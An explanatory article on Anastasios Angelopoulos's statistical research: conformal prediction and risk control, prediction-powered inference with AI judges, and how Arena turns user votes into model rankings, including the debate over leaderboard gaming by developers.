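# Anastasios Angelopoulos on conformal prediction and crowd-sourced model evaluation

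## Angelopoulos's work and how conformal prediction works

Anastasios N. Angelopoulos is a statistician and the chief executive of Arena, a company that ranks AI models by how people use and judge them. He studied electrical engineering at Stanford and took his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, under Michael I. Jordan and Jitendra Malik. He was then a postdoctoral scholar at Berkeley with Ion Stoica, who later co-founded Arena with him, according to Stanford Data Science's *Anastasios Angelopoulos*. His research centred on conformal prediction and on statistical guarantees for black-box systems, according to *Anastasios Angelopoulos*, a profile by Endeavor, a network for entrepreneurs. Matt Quinn's *In The Arena*, a profile published by Arena's investor Felicis, quotes him explaining that evaluation suited him because it involves the question "how do you make statistically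 valid claims about model performance".

All of this work concerns how to make reliable statements about a model while treating it as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs. A neural network that labels photographs of skin conditions may give its top diagnosis a score of 0.93, but diagnoses with that score are not necessarily right 93% of the time. The classical approach is to derive error bars from an assumed form for the distribution of the data, but such assumptions are hard to defend for images or text. Conformal prediction leaves the model unchanged, measures its errors on fresh labelled examples, and uses them to build a prediction set. This is a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a probability the user picks in advance, called the coverage. The guarantee is distribution-free, meaning that it holds for any data distribution and however good or bad the model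 is.

### From a score to a prediction set

The standard practical account is a tutorial by Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. It concentrates on the version called split conformal prediction. The user starts with a trained model, a tolerated error rate α (0.1 for 90% coverage) and a calibration set, which consists of n labelled examples that played no part in training. Then:

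1. Choose a score s(x, y), a number that is larger the worse the answer y agrees with the model's view of the input x. For a classifier, one minus the probability that the model assigns to y will do.
2. Compute the score of the true answer for each of the n calibration examples.
3. Sort these scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. (The brackets mean "round up".)
4. For a new input, keep every possible answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

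If the threshold is 0.85, the set for a new photograph contains every label to which the classifier gives a probability of at least 0.15. If the classifier gives "fox squirrel" 0.60, "grey fox" 0.25 and everything else less than 0.15, the set contains those two labels. For a blurrier photograph, it might give five labels 0.18 each, and the set would contain all five. For numerical predictions, a common score is the gap between the prediction and the true value divided by the model's estimate of its uncertainty, and the set becomes an interval.

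The guarantee holds for any choice of score, but the score largely determines how useful the sets are. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores are random noise, the method returns a random selection of labels, just large enough to reach the chosen coverage. A valid 90% set can therefore be useless, and it is impossible to tell from the coverage figure alone.

Conformal prediction predates Angelopoulos's work. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik developed the framework between 1996 and 1999, and Vovk, Harris Papadopoulos and Kostas Proedrou were among those who added the split version in 2002. An earlier introduction, *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007), applied the idea to nearest-neighbour methods, support-vector machines and ridge regression. The original "full" form of the method refits the model for every candidate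 answer, which is manageable for ridge regression but impractical for a large neural network. Angelopoulos and Bates instead built their account around an already trained network. They put a few lines of Python beside each procedure, supplied notebooks that run on real data, and collected the extensions and diagnostics in one place. They left the central theorem unchanged and credit it to Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders.

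### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes only that the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, and so are some dependent draws.

*Advances and Challenges in Conformal Prediction*, a set of lecture slides by Tibshirani (2022), begins with plain numbers and no model. If n numbers and one extra are all exchangeable, with no ties, the extra number is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n+1, so the chance that it is among the k smallest is k/(n+1).

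Now let the numbers be scores. The training data fixed the score function before anyone looked at the calibration set, so the score of the new example's true answer is exchangeable with the n calibration scores. The prediction set contains the true answer exactly when that score is no higher than the threshold, the k-th smallest calibration score. This happens exactly when the new score ranks among the k smallest of all n+1. With k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉,

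$$P(\text{the set contains the true answer}) = \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil}{n+1}.$$

Rounding up makes the coverage at least 1−α, and because it adds less than one to the numerator, the coverage cannot exceed 1−α+1/(n+1). Ties between scores can break the upper bound but not the lower one, and adding a little random noise to the scores removes the ties. If k is larger than n, no kth calibration score exists, so the method has to return every possible answer.

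If n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, then (n+1)(1−α) is 900.9, so the threshold is the 901st smallest score and the coverage is 901/1,001, or just over 90%.

That figure is an average over calibration sets as well as new examples, but a user has only one calibration set. For independent draws with a continuous score, the coverage from a particular set of 1,000 calibration examples is distributed like the 901st smallest of 1,000 uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. This distribution, Beta(901, 100), has a mean of about 0.90 and a standard deviation of about 0.0095, so most users will get coverage between 88% and 92%. Angelopoulos and Bates consider that enough for most purposes. To have a nine in ten chance of coverage within one percentage point of 90%, a user needs 2,491 calibration examples. For the same chance of being within a tenth of a point, a user needs 244,390.

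### An average can hide a badly served group

A diagnostic model could produce sets that contain the right answer for 95% of patients in a group that makes up 90% of the population, but for only 45% of everyone else. Its overall coverage would be 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. This would satisfy the theorem's 90% coverage guarantee, even though the sets would miss the right answer for more than half of the patients in the smaller group.

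Nothing exotic has to happen for this to occur. Everybody shares one threshold. If the model does worse on the smaller group, that group's scores run high, while the larger group supplies most of the calibration scores and so mostly determines where the threshold falls. Statisticians call the average version marginal coverage. What a patient would want is conditional coverage, a 90% probability given that patient's own characteristics:

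$$P(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x) \geq 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every } x.$$

Here X is the input, Y the true answer and C(X) the prediction set. No distribution-free method can guarantee conditional coverage in general with useful sets. Vovk, and later Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved impossibility results for continuous inputs, and *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) restates the conclusion that conditional coverage requires degenerate sets. When inputs vary continuously, the calibration set almost never contains another example with exactly the new patient's x. The data therefore cannot rule out that the answers behave very differently at that x, and a method that must be right for every distribution has to allow for this by including nearly every possible answer.

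Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, considered a weaker requirement, coverage within every group above some minimum size. A crude way to meet it is to raise overall coverage. If groups may be as small as a tenth of the population and each must have 90% coverage, 99% overall coverage is enough, because even if all the misses fall on one such group, they amount to at most a tenth of it. Barber and colleagues showed that, without assumptions about the distribution, no method can do substantially better, so protecting every conceivable group requires very wide sets. Better results are possible when inputs repeat. According to a result that Angelopoulos and Bates cite, intervals can shrink towards zero width only if the effective number of distinct inputs is smaller than the square of the sample size.

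Guaranteeing coverage for a few groups chosen in advance is much easier. One runs the procedure separately for each group, with its own calibration scores and threshold, and the original theorem then applies within each group. This does not guarantee coverage for groups that were not chosen. Each group also has fewer calibration examples, so its coverage varies more. If the smaller group above supplies 100 of the 1,000 calibration examples, the standard deviation of its coverage is about 0.03, three times the earlier figure. The groups can also be defined by the true answer, so that a cancer classifier can have 95% coverage both among patients with cancer and among those without.

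Angelopoulos and Bates recommend measuring the problem by computing coverage separately by group and by set size, because a set with one member looks like a confident answer but may be wrong more than 10% of the time. Tools for this are still being developed. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) treats such evaluation as a missing part of the practice and comes with an open-source package, covmetrics. These checks produce estimates, without the kind of guarantee the rank argument gives.

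### When the data change

Exchangeability fails whenever the new examples differ systematically from the calibration set, but some failures can be corrected. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a model that predicts diseases from MRI scans, calibrated on half infants and half adults and then used where 5% of patients are infants. If the relation between scan and disease is the same in both places, one can multiply the weight of each infant's score by 0.1 (5/50) and each adult's by 1.9 (95/50). This restores the full guarantee if the weights are right, though in practice they usually have to be estimated. For slow drift, one can give old examples less weight. A theorem bounds the resulting loss of coverage in terms of how far each old example's distribution is from today's, but nobody knows those distances exactly.

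With language models, the change can be sudden. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction (2026)* tested four models on questions with fixed answer options, using one threshold for all four and a 90% target. Coverage was 90.0% in the first round. It fell to 73.9% when the models then faced peers who unanimously backed a wrong answer, averaged over three runs that differed by a few tenths of a point. Peers who unanimously backed the right answer improved coverage, and of the conditions tested, only unanimous error caused a collapse. This does not contradict the theorem, because the scores under pressure were no longer exchangeable with the scores used for calibration. But a developer who had certified the system on first-round answers would still have had the wrong coverage figure for answers given under that pressure. The experimenters also pooled the four models into one predictor and found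 the problem described in the previous section, with a healthy average concealing a collapse on the questions that the attacker had targeted.

Much of Angelopoulos's later theoretical work drops exchangeability altogether and lets the threshold learn from its mistakes. The setting is a stream, such as daily forecasts of electricity demand, in which the true answer arrives after each prediction. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a feedback scheme of this sort in 2021, adjusting the error rate α as they went. The simplest version adjusts the threshold q directly:

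$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(\text{err}_t - \alpha),$$

where err is 1 if the set at time t missed the truth and 0 if it did not, and η is a step size. With α = 0.1, a miss raises the threshold by 0.9η and a hit lowers it by 0.1η, so the two balance at one miss for every nine hits. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{err}_t - \alpha = \frac{q_{T+1} - q_1}{\eta T}.$$

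If the scores are bounded, q stays bounded too, because once it is above the highest possible score there are no misses and it must decrease. The right-hand side therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows. The argument doesn't use probability, so it holds even for a sequence that an adversary chose.

Angelopoulos has three main papers in this line. Conformal PID control (2023, with Candès and Ryan Tibshirani) borrows from the controllers that engineers use to hold a temperature steady. It adds to the update above a correction for the accumulated surplus of misses and a forecast of the next score that can pick up trends and seasons. A constant step size leaves the threshold jittering even when the data are stable. His 2024 paper with Rina Barber and Bates shrinks the steps over time, so that the threshold settles at the right value for stable data while the long-run average coverage still holds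 for arbitrary sequences. Small steps make the threshold slow to react if the data change late. A 2025 paper with Jordan and Tibshirani generalises long-run coverage to gradient equilibrium, in which the gradients of a loss average out to zero over time. The gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the parameter would raise the loss, replaces misses minus α. One choice of loss gives long-run coverage again, and squared error gives predictions that are not too high or too low on average.

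This guarantee is much weaker than the one in the rank proof. It covers the share of misses over a long series of predictions and gives no probability for the next one. Misses can cluster just after an abrupt change, which may be when they matter most. A forecaster could meet a 10% miss target exactly by returning every possible answer nine days out of ten and none on the tenth. The true answer must also be known soon after each prediction, which rules out many medical uses.

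### Whether the sets help anyone decide

Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, attacked the usefulness of conformal prediction in a series of online posts in early 2024. Jessica Hullman (2024) sets out his argument and responds to it in *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?*. Recht argued that marginal guarantees are often not what a decision maker needs, and that acting on a prediction tends to change the data and so breaks exchangeability. Where a bad action can be corrected later, he thought a single best guess followed by correction was nearly as good as anything. He also thought the field fixated on guarantees at the expense of useful intervals, noting that one can get 95% coverage from two data points. In split conformal prediction, the threshold in that example would have to be the third smallest of two scores, which doesn't exist, so the set contains everything.

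Hullman, who studies how people reason with uncertain information, grants the limitations but replies that no method captures all the uncertainty in a prediction, so a method's value depends on the decision at hand and on what people would use otherwise. A hurried doctor who sees three candidate diagnoses may consider one that a single top guess would have left out. Andrew Gelman, commenting on the same post, argued that correction works for a run of small decisions, but that a single large one leaves little room to adapt. In his example, a forecast gives a candidate 49% of the vote with a standard deviation of 3 points, and "will lose" would be a terrible summary of it. (On a normal curve, that candidate wins more than one time in three.) There has been some theoretical progress on the point about actions changing the data. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution (2024)*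 proves that the guarantee extends in principle to any joint distribution. The general method requires far too much computation to use, but the paper derives workable versions for some cases in which an algorithm's own choices shift the inputs.

Experiments on whether prediction sets help people make better decisions have had mixed results. In *conformal prediction and people*, Hullman (2024) describes an experiment from her laboratory in which participants labelled images with help from a vision model. Some saw its top guess, some its top ten, and some a 95% prediction set. On familiar kinds of images the sets added little, and for some types of image they lowered accuracy. On altered images unlike the training data, people did slightly better with the sets than with either alternative, even though the sets averaged about 61 labels for the hard cases. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human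 Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a clearer benefit from a pre-registered randomised trial, in which people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage guarantee. This comparison isolates the benefit of letting set size vary with difficulty, but it doesn't test whether the sets help more than a single good guess.

Some of the disagreement arises because decision makers want different things. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, proved that prediction sets are the right summary for somebody who wants the best payoff they can count on with a given probability, say 90%. That person should choose the action whose worst outcome within the set is least bad. Many people want something else, such as the best average result, and Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025),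 in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, still call the relationship between coverage guarantees and decision makers' goals "murky". A commenter on Hullman's blog gave the example of a chatbot given symptoms that are more likely to mean heartburn than a heart attack, where the right advice may still be to go to hospital. Such problems need guarantees about losses other than missed coverage, because coverage counts a missed heart attack and a missed case of heartburn as the same error.

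## Conformal risk control and prediction-powered inference

In *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues replaced conformal prediction's all-or-nothing measure of error with a loss that the user chooses. For example, a developer could assign a loss of 1 to leaving a heart attack off a list of diagnoses and 0.05 to leaving off heartburn. Conformal risk control then keeps the expected loss on a new case at or below a limit α.

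Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos developed at about the same time, uses a model's predictions to estimate a quantity, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are correct. It gives no guarantee about any single new case.

### Limiting a chosen loss on new cases

Conformal risk control needs a setting λ that makes the output more cautious as it grows. A model that looks for tumours in images might mark every pixel to which it gives a tumour probability of at least 1−λ, so that raising λ marks more pixels and misses fewer. If B is the largest possible loss and R̂(λ) is the average loss on the n calibration examples, the rule is to take the smallest λ for which

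$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \leq \alpha.$$

With 1,000 examples, a maximum loss of 1 and a limit of 0.1, the average calibration loss can be at most 0.0991.

The B/(n+1) term accounts for the new case, whose loss is not yet known. If it were known, one could choose the smallest λ at which the average loss over all n+1 cases was at most α. Because the cases are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss at that λ would be at most α. The actual rule uses the worst possible loss, B, for the new case, so it never picks a smaller λ than this. Since the loss never rises with λ, the expected loss under the actual rule is also at most α. The proof also requires the most cautious setting to meet the limit, which it does here because marking every pixel misses nothing.

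Conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 if the set misses the true answer and 0 otherwise, and λ is the score threshold. The rule then requires the number of calibration misses, plus one, to be at most α(n+1). For 1,000 calibration examples and α = 0.1, this allows 99 misses, so the threshold is the 901st smallest score, as before.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on images of gut polyps, growths that can turn cancerous. The loss was the share of polyp pixels that the model failed to mark, and the limit was 10%. They pooled five public datasets, calibrated an existing model on 1,000 images and measured the loss on the other 781. Over 1,000 random splits, the missed share averaged 9.87%, just under the limit, as the theorem requires. The standard deviation was 1.14 points, so the missed share was probably above 10% in over 40% of the splits. That spread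 is partly noise from measuring the loss on only 781 images.

A model could also average 10% by missing a tenth of every polyp or by missing one polyp in ten entirely. Similarly, if one patient in 200 is having a heart attack, a system that misses every heart attack adds only 0.005 to the expected loss, which is below a limit of 0.01. The developer could raise the loss for a missed heart attack from 1 to 100, but B would then be 100, and B/(n+1) alone would exceed the limit with fewer than 9,999 calibration examples. Another option is to count any loss above some level as a miss and control how often that happens, though this doesn't limit how bad those cases are.

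### When more caution can raise the loss

The proof fails if extra caution can increase the loss. For example, a developer may want a classifier to answer only when its confidence is above a threshold, with at most 10% of those answers wrong. Raising the threshold usually lowers the error rate, but can increase it if some of the most confident answers are wrong and the answers removed are mostly right. When the loss can rise and fall in this way, the smallest setting that passes may be one where the calibration losses were low by chance. Angelopoulos and colleagues constructed examples in which the expected loss comes arbitrarily close to the maximum B, whatever limit the user chose. One repair is to replace the loss at each setting with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee, but the results are very cautious unless the original loss was nearly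 monotone.

*Learn then Test* (2021), by Angelopoulos, Bates, Candès, Jordan and Lei, uses hypothesis tests to avoid this problem. For each candidate setting, the null hypothesis is that the true expected loss exceeds α. The user computes a p-value from the calibration losses, corrects for the number of tests, and may then use any setting for which the test rejects the null. With 100 candidates and a 10% tolerance for error, the simplest correction requires a p-value of 0.001 or less. The loss can have any shape, and a setting can consist of several numbers.

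The guarantee is also of a different kind. With probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the calibration set, the expected loss at the chosen setting is at most α. Someone with only one calibration set may well prefer this to a guarantee that holds on average over all the sets they might have drawn, but it requires a more conservative choice of setting.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, returned to controlling the expected loss, but assumed stability instead of monotonicity. Suppose one chooses a setting from n+1 examples, then chooses again with one example left out. If the loss on the left-out example is on average at most β higher under the second choice, aiming for α−β on the full data keeps the expected loss on a new case at or below α. For monotone losses, β is zero and the result reduces to the original theorem.

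The difficulty is finding β. The paper proves a bound for any bounded loss with a safe setting at one end, provided that the user chooses from a fixed grid of settings. For 1,000 independent examples and 101 settings, the bound adds about 7.5 percentage points to α, which is too loose for most purposes. In his experiments Angelopoulos therefore estimated β by resampling the calibration data. For an image classifier that could abstain, with a target of 90% accuracy on the answers it gave, the estimate was 0.006. Accuracy was slightly below 90% without the correction and slightly above with it, while Learn then Test was more variable and much more conservative. For falsely marked pixels in the polyp images, the estimate was a negligible 0.00007. The resampling estimate has not yet been proved reliable, so a user who relies on it has only an approximate guarantee. *Conformal Risk Control under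 Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) instead proves finite-sample bounds on how far the expected loss can exceed the target.

### Estimating a quantity with a model's predictions

Suppose a researcher has a model's predictions for a large population but true measurements for only a small part of it. The average prediction is precise, but it inherits the model's bias. The average measurement is unbiased but imprecise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, in *Prediction-powered inference*, which appeared in *Science* in 2023, combined the two. With N unlabelled cases, n labelled ones and a model f, their estimate of a mean is

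$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(Y_j - f(X_j)\bigr).$$

The first term is the average prediction on the unlabelled cases. The second is the average of truth minus prediction on the labelled cases. If the model's predictions are five units too high on average, the second term averages minus five, which cancels the error in the first. The estimate is unbiased however bad the model is, as long as both groups of cases come from the same population and the labelled ones were not used in training. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that training the model on the same labels makes the confidence intervals too narrow.

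The variance is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\text{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(Y-f)}{n},$$

compared with Var(Y)/n for the measurements alone. N is usually large enough to make the first term tiny, so the predictions help when the model's errors vary less than the truth does.

Survey statisticians already knew this formula for a simple mean as the difference estimator. The 2023 paper extended the idea to quantiles and regression coefficients, using predictions from any black-box model. One demonstration tested whether chemical modifications of proteins are more common in regions that lack a fixed structure. It used many predictions of where those regions are from AlphaFold, a model that predicts protein structures, and a smaller set of experimental labels to correct the estimate.

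A sufficiently poor model makes this estimate worse than the measurements alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, dealt with this by giving the predictions a weight w:

$$\hat\theta_w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} Y_j + w\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f(X_j)\right).$$

Setting the weight w to 0 ignores the model, and setting it to 1 gives the original estimator. The best value is Cov(Y, f) / ((1 + n/N) Var(f)), which the user estimates from the data. This value is near zero when the model's predictions are almost uncorrelated with the true labels.

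### An AI judge with 500 human labels

Language-model developers often use one model to grade another's answers. Suppose an AI judge passes 70% of a chatbot's 50,000 answers. People and the judge both grade another 500, and the judge again passes 70%. It wrongly passes 10% of the 500 and wrongly fails 4%, so truth minus prediction averages 4% − 10% = −6%, and the corrected pass rate is 70% − 6% = 64%.

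The judge's errors have a variance of 0.14 − 0.06² = 0.1364. Dividing this by 500 and adding the small contribution from the 50,000 answers gives the variance of the estimate, which corresponds to a 95% margin of about ±3.3 points. The 500 human labels alone would give ±4.2, and matching ±3.3 without the judge would take about 830 human labels. The best weight w here is about 0.72, which narrows the margin to ±3.1, equivalent to using about 950 human labels alone. The correction is exactly unbiased at w = 1, but the margins rely on a normal approximation, which is good with 500 labels but would be poor with only a handful.

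*AutoEval Done Right* (2024), by Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, applied this method to model evaluation. It covers scores such as accuracy and comparisons in which a judge picks the better of two answers. For comparisons, the human labels can be preferences, such as the votes that Arena collects. The method then corrects the judge towards what voters prefer, but it does not remove any bias the voters have.

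### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on the savings. When both grades are pass or fail and the examples are a uniform random sample, no unbiased method that treats the grades as black boxes can beat the weighted estimator. Even with unlimited judged answers, the judge multiplies the value of the human labels by at most

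$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the true ones. They then showed that ρ² is at most one half whenever the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it is judging. A judge like this can at best double the value of the human labels, so it saves at most half of them.

Suppose, for example, that a chatbot gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge fails all 10 wrong answers but also 10 of the right ones. The judge agrees with the truth 90% of the time, yet half of its fail verdicts are false, and the multiplier is 1.8. If a chatbot is right 99% of the time and the judge fails 1% of answers at random, the judge agrees with the truth about 98% of the time but saves no labels.

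The judge in the invented example does not meet the theorem's condition, because it grades 86% of the answers correctly while only 64% of the chatbot's answers pass. A more general version would allow a multiplier of up to about 5 here, but the actual correlation gives only 1.9.

Dorner and colleagues also measured the best possible multiplier on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks with expert comparisons. With pass-or-fail grades, it stayed below two, often well below, except when the leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Having the judge give probabilities instead of verdicts raised the multiplier slightly. Judges have improved greatly since 2024, but so have the models they grade, and the limit depends only on how the two compare.

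Evaluators can sometimes get around this limit. Checking an answer can be much easier than producing it, and a developer with plenty of data can train a specialised judge. Using a much stronger model to grade a weaker one may also save more than half of the labels. The limit applies most clearly when a new model may be better than every available judge, which is the case evaluators care about most.

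### Comparing models and working with few labels

Comparing two models is harder than grading one, because a correction measured on one model may be wrong for the other. The invented judge passes about 94% of good answers and fails about 72% of bad ones. If it had the same error rates on a better chatbot with a true pass rate of 90%, it would pass 87% of the answers. Applying the six-point correction from the first evaluation would lower the estimate to 81%, even though 87% was already slightly too low. With these error rates, the judge overestimates the pass rate of any model whose true rate is below about 82% and underestimates it for any model above that.

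*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses those two error rates directly. If q₁ is the share of good answers the judge passes, q₀ is the share of bad answers it fails and p is its overall pass rate, the corrected rate is (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1). This gives 64% for the first chatbot and 90% for the second. The formula works for both only because the example assumes the judge has the same error rates on each. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the rates may differ between models, and argues that this makes comparisons more fragile than single scores. It is safest to collect human labels for each model, though this reduces the savings.

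The claim that a tuned weight never hurts holds only for large samples, because with few labels the weight itself is a noisy estimate. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that, for normally distributed data, the weighted estimator beats the labels alone only if the correlation between predictions and truth exceeds 1/√(n−2), where n is the number of labels. That threshold is 0.2 with 27 labels and less than 0.05 with 500, so this limitation matters mainly for very small studies or very weak models. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion by simulation, finding noticeable departures from its formulas only below about 20 labels. Its rule of thumb is that predictions reduce the number of labels needed by a fraction of about R², the share of the variation in the truth that the model explains.

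### When the judge is not free

All these savings are in human labels and leave out the judge's cost. Suppose one verdict from the invented judge costs a hundredth as much as a human label. Judging 50,500 answers then costs as much as 505 human labels, and the whole evaluation costs as much as 1,005. Spending that budget on human labels alone would have been better, since the evaluation was worth only about 950 human labels even with the best weight.

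Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out how to divide such a budget. In their scheme the cheap rater grades every answer, and the expensive rater grades each one with some probability π. Whenever the expensive rater does so, the evaluator divides the difference between the two grades by π, which keeps the estimate unbiased. The best fixed probability is

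$$\pi = \sqrt{\frac{c_g}{c_h}\cdot\frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{Var}(H)-\text{MSE}}},$$

where c_g and c_h are the costs of the cheap and expensive grades, H is the expensive grade and MSE is the average squared difference between the two. If the MSE is too close to Var(H) or above it, the best policy is to use the expensive rater every time. In the invented example π comes to about 12%. The same budget then pays for about 7,500 judged answers, 930 of them also graded by people, and is worth about 1,400 human labels.

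The probability of getting an expensive grade can also vary from answer to answer. Under the best policy, it is higher where the cheap rater is more likely to be wrong. It is proportional to the square root of the cheap rater's expected squared error, and reaches 1 when that error is large enough. How much this helps depends on whether some answers are harder to grade than others and whether the harder ones can be identified.

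Angelopoulos and colleagues tested both policies by estimating how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 on prompts from Chatbot Arena. The active policy reached a typical error of five percentage points with about 40% of the budget needed when using the expensive rater alone. However, the expensive rater was a majority vote of ten Gemini judgements rather than a person, and the cheap one was a small model trained by the researchers to predict Gemini's verdicts. Savings of more than half are possible with this kind of specialised judge. The researchers had also set the policy using comparisons between other models, and the gains were smaller when they had to use the first 200 expensive grades to learn it. On a question-answering dataset with real human labels, both policies still beat human grading alone, but choosing which answers to send to people was barely better than choosing them at random. A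 policy with access to the cheap rater's true errors often did much better, so the main obstacle is predicting where a judge will be wrong.

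## The case for ranking models by users' votes

Prediction-powered inference needs some true labels, but open-ended chats have no set of correct answers to supply them. Angelopoulos's solution is to have users judge the answers by voting, as they do on Arena. The site opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a Berkeley research project, and Angelopoulos, Wei-Lin Chiang and Ion Stoica turned it into a company two years later. By June 2026 Arena counted more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes.

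Angelopoulos bases his case for the platform on four claims: nobody can memorise fresh prompts from real users, votes track what people find valuable, one ranking can summarise many users, and the company behind the ranking is neutral.

### How votes become scores

In a battle, a visitor types any prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models that the platform chooses. The visitor can keep chatting before picking a winner, declaring a tie or marking both answers as bad, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes. The site names the models only after the vote, so a model's reputation cannot influence it.

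A plain win rate would flatter a model that happened to meet weak opponents. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, a paper that Angelopoulos co-wrote, therefore used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor one score s and derives the chance of winning from the difference:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(s_i-s_j)/400}}.$$

The fitted scores are those that make the recorded votes most probable. The 400 in the formula comes from the chess Elo scale, on which a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one. If ties are dropped, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of votes, since 1/(1 + 10^−0.25) ≈ 0.64, and a model with a 10-point lead wins 51.4%. Arena has usually counted a tie as half a win for each model, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025). Under that method, the 64% is the share of votes the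 model wins plus half the share that are ties.

The pairing is random but not uniform. Chiang and colleagues proposed showing a pair more often when another vote on it would reduce uncertainty more, and giving votes on frequent pairs less weight to compensate. In their simulation, this reduced the number of votes needed to estimate head-to-head win rates by about a third, but the number needed to estimate the scores by only 5%.

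The confidence intervals come from a "sandwich" formula, which remains valid in large samples even if people's choices do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. In that case, the intervals describe the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores. Unlike the conformal guarantees, they are approximate for any finite number of votes. They also account only for random variation in which votes were collected, so they can be narrow even if voters prefer answers for superficial reasons, such as having more emojis.

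Since November 2025, Arena has shown a rank spread beside each model's rank. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. In December 2025 the company, then called LMArena, released the ranking code as an open-source package, Arena-Rank.

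The 2024 paper covered about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on about 50 models. Seventy-seven percent of the conversations were in English, and the largest of 600 topic clusters held only 1% of the prompts. Chiang and colleagues warned that the users were probably mostly hobbyists and researchers.

### Fresh prompts, and developers who learn what voters like

The questions in a fixed test tend to end up in training data, so a model can score well from memory, which it can't do with questions that users have not yet typed. In their summary of a late-2025 interview with Angelopoulos, *LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, Latent Space's hosts describe the evaluation he wants as "constantly fresh, immune to overfitting".

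Fresh prompts protect against memorised answers, but a developer can still tune a model to voters' preferences. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on the leaderboard with a different version from the one Meta released to the public. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 battles, added the public version to the leaderboard and tightened its rules.

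Later that month Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that the problem was systematic. Several of them worked at Cohere, whose models Arena ranks. They counted 27 private variants from Meta on the main arena in the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Developers could test many variants and release the one that scored best. Google and OpenAI had each received about 20% of the battle data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%.

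Publishing only the best of several variants' scores inflates the result even if the variants are identical. Suppose 27 equally good variants each get a score with a standard error of 10 points, and the errors are independent and normal. The largest of the 27 errors averages about 2.0 standard errors, so the top score is about 20 points too high on average. Based on that score, the model would be expected to win 53% of decided votes against an equally good opponent, instead of 50%.

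A standard error of 10 is realistic for a lightly tested model. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere vision model, which scored 1052 and 1069 with margins of about ±20. Four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. Arena replied that the identical copies' intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who can choose which score to publish still benefits from the noise.

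Arena had a better objection to the paper's simulation, for which the paper reports gains of around 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and around 50 points from 20 variants in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note, says that the result depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants' scores varied. The note also distinguishes luck from real differences between variants, and argues that finding the best variant is part of what a benchmark is for. Arena estimated that luck added about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is plausible. With 3,000 votes against equal opponents, the standard error is about 6 points, and the best of 50 scores is on average 2.25 standard errors too high. That gives about 14 points, or somewhat less once ties are counted.

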